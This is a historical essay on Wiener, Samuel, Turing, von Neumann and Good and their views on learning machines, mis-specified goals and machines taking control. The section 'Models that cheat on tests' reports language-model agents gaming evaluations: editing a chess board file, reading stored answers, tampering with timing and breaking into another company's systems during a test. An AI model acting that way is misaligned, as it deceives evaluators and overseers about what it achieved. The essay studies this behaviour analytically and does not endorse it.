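By the end of the 1950s, Wiener no longer took comfort from how crude machines were. On 27 December 1959 he lectured on their dangers to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and the conclusion that a machine must therefore always stay under its makers' control. He thought this belief had led people to laugh off Butler's prediction that machines might take over.

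His argument has three parts, and none of them is very alarming alone. Machines act faster than people can understand their actions, machines that learn find strategies their makers did not foresee, and people describe what they want incompletely. Speed does no harm if the machine has the right purpose, and people can stop a machine with the wrong purpose if it acts slowly enough for them to see where it is heading. But when a fast machine that learns is given an incomplete description of what its owners want, they may find out what they really asked for only after it has finished.

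Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But they may not understand what it is doing until it has done it, even if it is no cleverer than they are. He compared this to driving. If a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and the driver needs one second to react, the car covers 30 metres before he touches the brake, so braking can't save him from a wall 25 metres ahead.

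### A program that learned to beat its maker

Wiener took his evidence about learning from the program that Samuel had written at IBM to play draughts, which Americans call checkers.

Von Neumann's game theory did not describe how this program played, and Wiener doubted that it described any serious contest. In noughts and crosses, a player can consider every possible sequence of moves and find a policy that never loses. Nobody could do that for draughts in 1960. (A team of computer scientists finally managed it in 2007, after 18 years, and found that perfect play leads to a draw.)

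Wiener also repeated his 1948 objection that real opponents are seldom perfect. Admiral Nelson knew from past battles that Britain's continental enemies had little experience at sea, so he took risks that would have been reckless against an equal. Wiener argued that if Nelson had assumed his enemies would always find the best reply, he would have fought a long, indecisive war and might have lost it.

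The smuggler in the earlier example of minimax faces the same choice. Choosing his road at random guarantees him an average gain of 2. If he notices that the customs officer watches the coast nine days in ten, he can take the mountain road every time and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But the officer may be setting a trap, and the smuggler gains nothing on the day the officer moves to the mountains. By following minimax, the smuggler gives up the extra 0.7 in return for safety from traps. Wiener was right that good players study their opponents, but the cautious policy is not necessarily a mistake.

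A program that learns from past games is doing roughly what Nelson did. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described a program that scores each legal move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as command of the board, freedom to move and number of pieces. Each feature has a weight, and Wiener imagined these weights changing from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. The table applies his weights to two moves with invented features.

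| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 9, 4, 4 | Score at 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 42 | 37 |
| Move B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 39 | 38 |

At first the program plays move A. Between games it calculates from its record which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins, and adopts them. It then plays move B, although no one told it to prefer B. A trick that used to beat the program may stop working.

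Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the program could beat the man who had programmed it. He concluded that such programs show originality and escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers. He saw no definite limit to the process, since a machine might learn tactics, then strategy, then how much of the past is worth learning from. Still, he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. Friends had told him that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and a computer earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983, near the end of that range. They were wrong to expect that people would then lose interest in chess.

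### Winning a war on points

Draughts suits a learning machine well because nobody disputes who has won. Wiener turned next to nuclear war, where the meaning of winning is far less clear. He thought learning machines would quite likely decide one day when to launch nuclear missiles, and that simpler automatic devices probably already had some part in the decision.

Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do, and somebody would have to write rules for scoring them. RAND's mathematicians had already written such rules in 1954, with fixed losses for each hydrogen-bomb attack.

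Suppose the rules give 3 points for every enemy city destroyed and take away 1 point for every city lost at home.

| Plan | Enemy cities destroyed | Own cities lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at peace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | 20 | 30 | 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 |

A machine that looks for the highest score will choose to attack, and the country will lose 30 cities in a war it did not have to fight. Wiener called this kind of result a "nominal victory on points". Nothing has malfunctioned. The rules may even have been sensible for their original purpose, perhaps comparing plans once a war had begun, but they are disastrous when peace is an option.

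Counting losses at home more heavily can't make up for the rules' failure to count killing foreigners against an attack. If each city lost at home subtracts 3 points, the attack scores 60 − 90 = −30, which is worse than the 0 for peace. But a surprise attack that destroyed 20 cities and lost only 10 would score 30 again. Even if each loss subtracted 1,000 points, an attack that lost no cities would still beat peace by 60 to 0.

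The Soviet Estonian academician Gustav Naan made a joke of this in his introduction to a 1969 translation of Wiener. *Aivar Kulli ajalootund. Tehisaru vanaisa Norbert Wiener* reprints the passage. A man in country X who worships machines asks a supremely clever computer for the best strategy in a nuclear war against country Y. He defines victory as inflicting considerably heavier losses than X suffers. The computer finds a plan under which Y's losses are twice X's. Someone then thinks to ask how large these losses are, and the answer is 210 per cent of Y's population and 105 per cent of X's.

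The figures are impossible and meant as a joke, but they satisfy the definition. Naan's point was that a computer's answers always take the form "if this, then that", and people have to supply the "if". A programmer could rule out Naan's plan by capping losses at 100 per cent, but a plan that killed everyone in Y and half the people in X would still satisfy the definition.

### Wishes, brooms and bottles

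Wiener looked for older versions of the problem in stories about magic, where he thought magic carries out requests literally. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot remember the words that stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, an English couple get three wishes and use the first to ask for £200. Machinery at the factory where their son works then kills him, and the company offers them £200. They use the second wish to bring him back, and when something knocks at the door, they use the third to send it away.

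The couple got their money at the cost of their son because they had not ruled that out in their wish. But literal-mindedness alone doesn't explain the story. There are thousands of ways to come by £200 and hardly any involve a death, so a merely literal granter of wishes would probably have done no harm. An Indian holy man put a spell on the paw to show the folly of defying fate, and the story reads as if something were out to hurt the paw's owners. Another of Wiener's examples, the fisherman and the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, does not fit his theme. That genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives by tricking him back into the jar.

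Machines bear no grudges, so Wiener's argument depends on some other reason to expect harm. The war game suggests that a plan can often score higher by causing harm that the score leaves out, just as the new process at the dye works looked better as long as nobody counted its effect on the river. A machine searching for the highest score will then tend to choose harmful plans, even if nobody wished for harm. This is likely when ignoring the harm brings a large gain, and unlikely when, as with the £200, there are plenty of harmless ways to succeed.

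Wiener gives the industrial example of a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. For example, if the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000, he has 7.2 million unsold bottles after 180 days.

Six months is plenty of time to look in a warehouse, so the owner's problem is really a lack of information, not the machine's speed. He could switch it off at any moment, but that is of little use if he doesn't know when he should. Wiener made that distinction with another medical comparison. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles, but he can't stand up because his brain doesn't receive signals about the position of his limbs. Ataxia can disable a person as badly as paralysis.

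This led Wiener to a warning that writers on AI still quote. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interruption matters because, when people can watch and correct a machine as it runs, they can add what they forgot, so a rough statement of the purpose may be good enough.

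### The clever slave

A more intelligent servant could see what an incomplete instruction leaves out, but Wiener thought it would also be harder to control. He argued that slavery, even apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself, because an owner wants a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also subservient, and nobody can be completely both. He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must have controlled their masters more than they obeyed them. He expected machines to come closer to the dominance Butler had foreseen as they became more capable.

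This danger differs from that of the bottle factory, which obeys its instructions too well, because the philosopher doesn't really obey his at all. Wiener moved from one to the other without much explanation, but the two are connected. If a clever slave ran the bottle factory, he would stop when the warehouse was full, disobeying his instructions in order to do what the owner wanted. A servant who can do that can also decide that he knows better than the owner in other matters.

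"Contradiction" is too strong a word. Good secretaries fill gaps in instructions every day, and they ask when something important is in doubt. Wiener's claim concerns *complete* intelligence and *complete* subservience, and few employers need either. The enslaved philosopher also had a strong reason to use his intelligence against his master, since he presumably wanted to be free. Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would want anything similar.

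### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

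That is a good answer to the passage about slavery. A slave dominates his master because he has wishes of his own, so if a machine has none, the comparison doesn't support Wiener's argument. It also answers readers who took "escape" from control to mean that a program had begun to rebel.

The rest of Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having wills. The bottle factory has no desires, and the war machine selects an attack because 30 is greater than 0. Wiener used genies and talismans because, in stories, they do what people say instead of what people mean, and a machine can do that without having wishes. Someone can therefore accept everything Samuel wrote about wills and magic and still expect the factory to bankrupt its owner.

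Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out that nobody has put in, is true if it means that the program and its data determine everything the machine does. But Wiener's warning is about foresight, so to refute it Samuel needed the claim to mean that the programmer knows what the machine will do, which is often false. Turing had already proved in 1936 that a person can know all of a machine's rules and still be unable to predict what it will do.

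In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features that he thought had something to do with the game. He did not tell it how much weight to give each feature, or even whether a feature was good or bad, because he did not know. His procedure produced the final weights, so in one sense they were his, but he could not have written them down beforehand.

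Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes quite well where Wiener saw the danger. The factory owner intends to make money, and the intention he gives the factory is to make bottles. In the war game, the intention to win leads, under rules that people set, to the subsidiary intention of destroying cities. Samuel treated the human origin of these intentions as reassuring, but the person who supplied the first one may never have examined what would follow from it.

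Samuel could have used the same draughts program to make a better objection to Wiener. The program surprised him, but however long it practised, it could only choose among legal moves. It therefore shows that a learning machine can find unforeseen strategies, but not that it will cause unforeseen harm. Wiener was worried about consequences outside the game, which a machine can cause only if it can act outside the game.

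The program was also weaker than its reputation suggested. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM described as a former state champion, though he did not win the state title until 1966. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, quoted on the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* page, later went over the game using a far stronger program he had written. Nealey lost through an elementary blunder, and Samuel's program later blundered too, but he failed to exploit it. Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. A year later, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

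Samuel's argument still fails despite this, because Wiener's point required only that the program beat the man who had built it. But this is evidence against what some newspaper readers believed in 1962, that a machine had mastered the game and that others would soon overtake the human mind.

### Wiener's answers in 1964

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener returned to the claim that programmers build everything in. He agreed that this is true in one sense, but wrote that the designer need not have foreseen all the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would easily have beaten his own program, but for a while it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and could win again after a little more practice.

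The inference is not quite sound, because a person can know exactly how an opponent will play and still lose if the opponent calculates further ahead in the time available. Samuel's defeats prove only that he could not work out the program's moves quickly enough at the board. With a week to study its habits, he might not have found them surprising. This hardly matters for Wiener's wider argument, since people who need a week to understand a machine cannot stop it within the hour.

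*God and Golem* also considers the safeguards that engineers had proposed. One was the "failsafe" device, which makes equipment fail harmlessly. A failsafe pump, for instance, empties itself when it breaks down instead of exploding under pressure. Wiener thought such devices necessary but not sufficient, because an engineer can design a safe failure only for dangers he has already recognised. Bridgman had raised a similar objection in 1946 to the physicists' assurances about the ocean.

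Wiener had more faith in keeping people involved. People usually get what they want through feedback, and can turn back if the work is going wrong. If the feedback happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, catastrophe becomes much more likely. He said he would very much hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

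For work that no one can reduce to rules, he suggested using a human judge. He doubted that linguists could write exact rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's attempts, as a teacher corrects a pupil, until it needed only an occasional refresher course. The expert's judgment would be the criterion, so nobody would have to write one down.

A safeguard that depends on human judgment fails if people would rather not judge. Wiener thought that some admirers of machines wanted a subordinate who never talks back, and that others wanted to avoid responsibility. He compared the second group to a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so each man can believe he did not kill. He expected the official who starts the next nuclear war to ease his conscience in the same way.

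Wiener put the argument more bluntly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964. He said that a machine's criterion for winning a war must be what people really want and "not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise a computer could win the war "technically" and destroy everything. He did not object to computers that work out what would happen if someone pressed the button in various circumstances, especially if they could show people when not to press it. He also estimated that people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, but didn't explain the figure.

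When the interviewer asked about machines that are smarter than people, Wiener replied that if people let such machines defeat them, it would be suicide, not assassination. Samuel could have accepted that. He had written in 1962, in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a draft comment on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Both men blamed people for what machines do, but they disagreed about whether those people would be able to stop it.

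### Models that cheat on tests

AI researchers now call one form of the failure that Wiener described "specification gaming". It means scoring well on a task's stated measure without doing what people meant the measure to capture. Since 2025, many examples have come from language models, the systems behind chatbots, working as agents that run commands on a computer.

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) describes an experiment close to Samuel's game. The researchers told several models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Samuel's program could only choose legal moves, but these models had access to the computer that held the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview altered the file that recorded the position of the pieces so that its own side was winning. In its written reasoning, it noted that the task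 was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It could hardly have won honestly, and it cheated in only a minority of runs, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary work.

METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found similar behaviour in tests not designed to provoke it. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer for comparison. The model's program found that answer in the computer's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR found cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where the model could usually see how the scoring worked, but in under 1 per cent of runs on a larger set of more ordinary tasks.

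By June 2026 the problem was large enough to spoil a measurement. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and it had already warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The gap shows that the model's score meant little until people had reviewed the runs and decided which successes were real, though it does not show that the model was dangerous.

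Most of these cases did no harm beyond a wasted test. Someone who shares Samuel's view today could fairly say that somebody wrote a careless scoring program and should write a better one. That reply is weaker when the machine can act outside its test. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

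A better objection to Wiener is that today's machines are not very literal-minded. If someone asks a chatbot how to get £200 quickly, the sum the couple wished for on the monkey's paw, it suggests something harmless, such as selling a bicycle or working an extra shift. It usually copes with vague or badly worded requests too. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which cont
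ains much evidence of what people want and take for granted. Companies then train them further on human ratings of their answers, much as Wiener planned to teach a translating machine.

The evidence on cheating supports this objection. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour had followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. A model that had misread its instructions would presumably have said yes. So if literalness means failing to grasp what people mean, it does not explain these cases.

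Training is the likelier explanation. Companies train models on tasks such as programming partly by scoring their output automatically, and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more common. If altering a test earns the same score as solving the problem, the training procedure reinforces both. The procedure is then as literal as anything in Wiener's stories, even though the resulting model can infer what a user wants. On this view, Wiener was right that people must check the criterion they give a learning machine, but the machine itself need not be naive, though he expected it to be.

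*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether models follow written instructions or pursue a high score when the two conflict. It changed programming exercises so that the automatic tests contradicted the written description. A program that follows the description must fail these tests, so every pass is a sign that the model pursued the score instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the exercises in one set. Clear instructions to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating greatly on some exercises and less on others. In METR's tests, o3 often continued cheating after similar instructions.

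## Did Turing and von Neumann expect machines to take over?

In 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines cleverer than everybody were possible at all, people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wiener's bottle factory, by contrast, could ruin its owner without being any cleverer than he was. Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant his prediction. Writers often name von Neumann alongside him, but on weaker evidence. Von Neumann wrote about technology in general outgrowing the Earth, and his best-known remark on the subject survives only in a friend's recollection.

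### The objections Turing listed

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory, a government research centre. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would plan its instructions, and servants, who would feed it punched cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's humour (Gonçalves, 2023), quotes his prediction that the masters might refuse to let this happen and protect their work with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

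The next year, in a report for the same laboratory, Turing listed five objections to the idea of an intelligent machine. People were unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and he thought intellectuals had more to lose than others. Some also believed on religious grounds that trying to build such a machine was "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the Greek gods. Turing called both objections purely emotional, and thought that producing the machines would do more to answer them than any argument. The other three were that machinery had so far done only simple, repetitive jobs, that theorems in logic limit what a machine can prove, and that any intelligence a machine showed would really be its maker's. He compared the last to giving a teacher credit for whatever his pupil discovers.

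Turing's best-known article, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. In it, Turing (1950) set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a test instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in this test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

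He then answered nine objections, five of which developed those in his 1948 report. The new ones were that a machine has no feelings, that nerves do not work in separate steps as a digital computer does, that no set of rules can cover everything a person does, and that people may be telepathic. (Turing took the last one seriously, because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming.)

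Only one of the nine objections Turing considered concerns danger. In what he named the "Heads in the Sand" objection, people hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing did not think this was substantial enough to need refuting. He wrote that these people needed consolation, which they might perhaps find in the transmigration of souls. His answer is logically right, since a thing can be both dreadful and possible, but it does not help someone who is frightened because they believe that machines *will* think.

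In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that Babbage's planned engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a fact without seeing everything that follows from it. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he took this as an encouraging sign that the machine was getting closer to intelligence. Ten years later, Wiener used the same observation to warn that a machine's owner might not be able to stop it in time.

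### Jefferson and the sonnet

Turing took the objection about feelings from Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon and professor at Manchester University, where Turing had worked since 1948. In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of its own thoughts and feelings, not by "the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He argued that no machine could feel pleasure or grief, though engineers could easily build one that signalled them.

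Jefferson had political reasons too. Gonçalves quotes his complaint that "the concept of thinking like machines" lent itself to political dogmas hostile to human happiness and weakened religious beliefs that good conduct had depended on.

The Times reported the lecture and asked Turing for a reply. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He thought it a little unfair to compare machine poetry with human poetry, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the newspaper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's views. The British Medical Journal thought he probably had not meant the remark about sonnets too seriously.

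Turing gave a fuller answer in the 1950 article. He argued that if the only proof of thought is to feel oneself thinking, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice people give each other the benefit of the doubt, and an examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions about it. Turing imagined a machine that had compared someone to a summer's day in a sonnet and, when asked why it hadn't chosen a winter's day, answered that nobody wants to be compared to one. He doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance". This is a good reply to anyone who judges other people by what they say. It doesn't show that the machine feels anything, and Turing granted that there was still a mystery about consciousness.

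In January 1952 Turing and Jefferson argued in person in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). They were joined by Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician who had taught Turing at Cambridge, and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, who chaired. Turing declined to define thinking, beyond calling it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". Jefferson objected that a machine has no environment to struggle with, whereas a man thinks while worrying about his living and his taxes. Braithwaite suggested that a machine would need something like appetites before it could take an interest in one thing more than another. Newman asked about a test in which the interrogator could ask anything, and Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance. Jefferson ended by saying he hoped to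 hear two machines discuss one day why human beings think that they think.

Jefferson's objection has little bearing on whether machines could take over. A machine might feel nothing and still plan better than people, just as a torpedo feels nothing when it sinks a ship. Braithwaite's point is more relevant, because a machine without appetites or some equivalent would have no reason of its own to take control of anything.

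### Two talks in 1951

Turing made his strongest statements about the future in two talks the year before that discussion. The BBC broadcast the first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, its radio service for serious music, literature and talks. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) estimates that a Third Programme broadcast had about 90,000 listeners at that time.

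Five British computer pioneers spoke in the series, and the first three each assessed Lovelace's remark. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, accepted it and said that a machine carries out "literally and blindly" what the programmer has thought out. Newman had reservations, because even the person who writes a program may be unable to predict the course of the calculation. Turing agreed that a working machine does only what people order it to do, but he did not think those people must know what their orders will lead to.

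Turing then said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also overtake mankind, he said, but nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

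Turing's power switch works only if the person holding it knows which moments are strategic, and Wiener's factory owner did not.

Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He spent most of it on how a machine might learn. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything people had said to it and every move it had made. When it had to choose, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out. At first it might simply choose what had worked most often, so if attacking had worked in seven similar chess games and defending in three, it would attack. A schoolmaster would use two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to teach it which outcomes were good. Later the machine would come to treat other things as desirable because they had regularly gone with pleasure.

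He then asked his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were a genuine possibility. Turing predicted that intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear was probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

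Butler's machines gain control because people come to depend on them, so Turing may have had something slower than a revolt in mind. He did not explain how machines would get control or why they would want it. Under his own design, though, a machine that had learned to seek whatever went with pleasure might have a reason to take the keys from the schoolmaster. Turing did not draw that conclusion, and expected only that the schoolmaster would eventually not need to "apply the cane".

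### Was Turing serious?

Turing probably meant what he said. He made much the same point every year from 1947 to 1951, and wrote in 1950 that concealing his beliefs would serve no useful purpose. In the Third Programme talk he said the prospect of cleverer machines "can give us anxiety". But this was a forecast rather than a warning. People who give a warning usually want their listeners to act on it, and Turing suggested no precaution apart from the power switch. He also wanted the machines built, and near the end of the 1950 article he hoped that they would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

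Other scholars think Turing was joking about machines taking over. Gonçalves cites the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who wrote in 2015 that Turing was making fun of the fear of machines running out of control, although she found "a serious edge" to his humour. He also cites Jack Copeland, an editor of Turing's papers, who in 2004 called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Copeland's introduction to a reprint of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing reading passages from the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

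Gandy also said that Turing wrote the article as propaganda, to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. Turing could have giggled at his own jokes about theology and still meant his main claim. Copeland's phrase is even weaker evidence, because it describes how hackneyed the idea seemed in 2004, not what Turing intended half a century earlier.

Gonçalves argues that the jokes were aimed at intellectuals who protected their position by insisting that no machine could really think. In November 1946 Hartree had written to The Times to reject the term "electronic brain". Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, supported him, writing that the new machines could imitate only the unconscious, automatic part of the brain. Three months later Turing gave his lecture about masters and gibberish. On this reading,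 Turing objected to a future in which machines replaced clerks but not professors, and hoped that individuals would bring up their own machines like children, which would spread power more evenly.

The first half of that account has good support, because Turing made fun of intellectuals in 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951. There is much less evidence for the utopia. Gonçalves quotes no passage in which Turing says that machines would share out power, and in the *Erewhon* passage the machines end up with it themselves. Turing also told his Third Programme listeners that the whole species would feel humbled, not just intellectuals. Gonçalves relies partly on Turing's phrase "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", and applies it to a long list of abilities that includes kindness, a sense of humour and falling in love. In Turing's article, the phrase refers only to a machine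 that improves its own programs by observing the results of its behaviour.

Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, wrote that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". That description fits the evidence better than reading him as only joking or only serious. Turing seems to have thought that machines might overtake people, and to have enjoyed the discomfort this idea caused. There is little sign that the prospect frightened him.

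### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

Von Neumann, who knew Turing from Princeton, where Turing took his doctorate in 1938, worried instead that the world had become too small for its technology. He argued this in "Can We Survive Technology?", published in Fortune magazine in June 1955.

Von Neumann argued that industrial machinery let people act faster, but human reactions and habits stayed much the same, so people used the extra speed mainly to work on a larger scale rather than to do the same things in less time. For generations, businesses and states had room to spread over new territory, and he thought this expansion had worked as a safety device. By 1955, in his view, it was failing because the largest technologies could affect the whole planet and there was nowhere left to expand. He concluded that the crisis came from how technology is related to geography and political organisation,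 not from accidents or human error.

For example, an army marching 30 kilometres a day needs 100 days to cross a country 3,000 kilometres wide, so the government has time to raise troops or negotiate. A bomber flying at 500 kilometres an hour crosses it in six hours, so the country's size no longer protects it.

Von Neumann's most striking example was the climate. He wrote that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He expected governments to be able to change climates deliberately within a few decades, for instance by spreading coloured material on ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted. A country that did this for its own benefit would also change its neighbours' weather. People would then be causing unintended harm by using a tool as they intended.

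Von Neumann saw no way to keep the useful technologies and ban the dangerous ones, because both come from the same knowledge. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He recommended patience, flexibility and intelligent judgment from day to day, although his mathematics had encouraged others to replace judgment with rules.

In the essay, von Neumann treated computers as part of automation, which he traced back to the governor on James Watt's steam engine. He did not describe a machine with goals of its own, or even one that carries out an order too literally.

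### What Ulam remembered

The remark about a "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's friend and colleague at Los Alamos. In May 1958, fifteen months after von Neumann's death, Ulam published a tribute to him in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. He recalled their conversation about accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

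In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0, and has no value at 0. An *essential* singularity is more erratic. The standard example, e^(1/x), is about 22,000 when x is 0.1 and about 0.00005 when x is −0.1, so its behaviour near 0 depends on the direction of approach. If Ulam chose the word carefully, he meant that nobody could predict what lay beyond that point, but he may only have wanted a vivid term.

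Ulam was paraphrasing an undated conversation from memory and did not make clear which of them had used the word. His sentence agrees well with the 1955 essay, so it is probably a fair account of von Neumann's views on the pace of change. But it is poor evidence that he expected machines to outthink people, because it mentions neither computers nor intelligence.

Von Neumann came closer to the idea of independent machines in a 1948 lecture on automata. He described a machine that reads a coded description and builds whatever it describes. With a second device to copy the description and a third to run the other two in turn, the whole assembly can build another like itself and give it the instructions for building the next. He also suggested that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equal or better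 ones.

Butler had thought that machines would keep people alive because they needed people to build new machines. A self-reproducing machine would not need people for that. But von Neumann was asking whether self-reproduction is logically possible, and he gave his automata no aims beyond following a description.

### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, was the first in this circle to set out in detail how machines might surpass human intelligence. He joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941 and worked under Turing as a statistician on German naval messages. Good recalled that they discussed making a machine play chess that year. He later defended Turing's view that theorems in logic do not rule out machines with human abilities, according to *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges on the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. Good therefore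 had ample opportunity to absorb Turing's ideas, but the argument that made him famous goes beyond anything Turing published.

I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

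"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine designs a successor 10 points better than itself. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each is 10 per cent larger than the one before, the first ten improvements add up to about 159 points and the gains keep growing.

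The same arithmetic determines whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or explodes, a comparison Turing had used in 1950. He wrote that most human minds resemble a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply, while a few minds respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do this too, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. Good proposed a mechanism, machines that design machines, but did not show that the process would stay above the critical level.

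Good's definition also compares the machine with a single person, but large teams design computers, and those teams need factories, materials and time for tests. A machine could be cleverer than any one engineer and still improve its successors slowly if it had to wait for the same factories.

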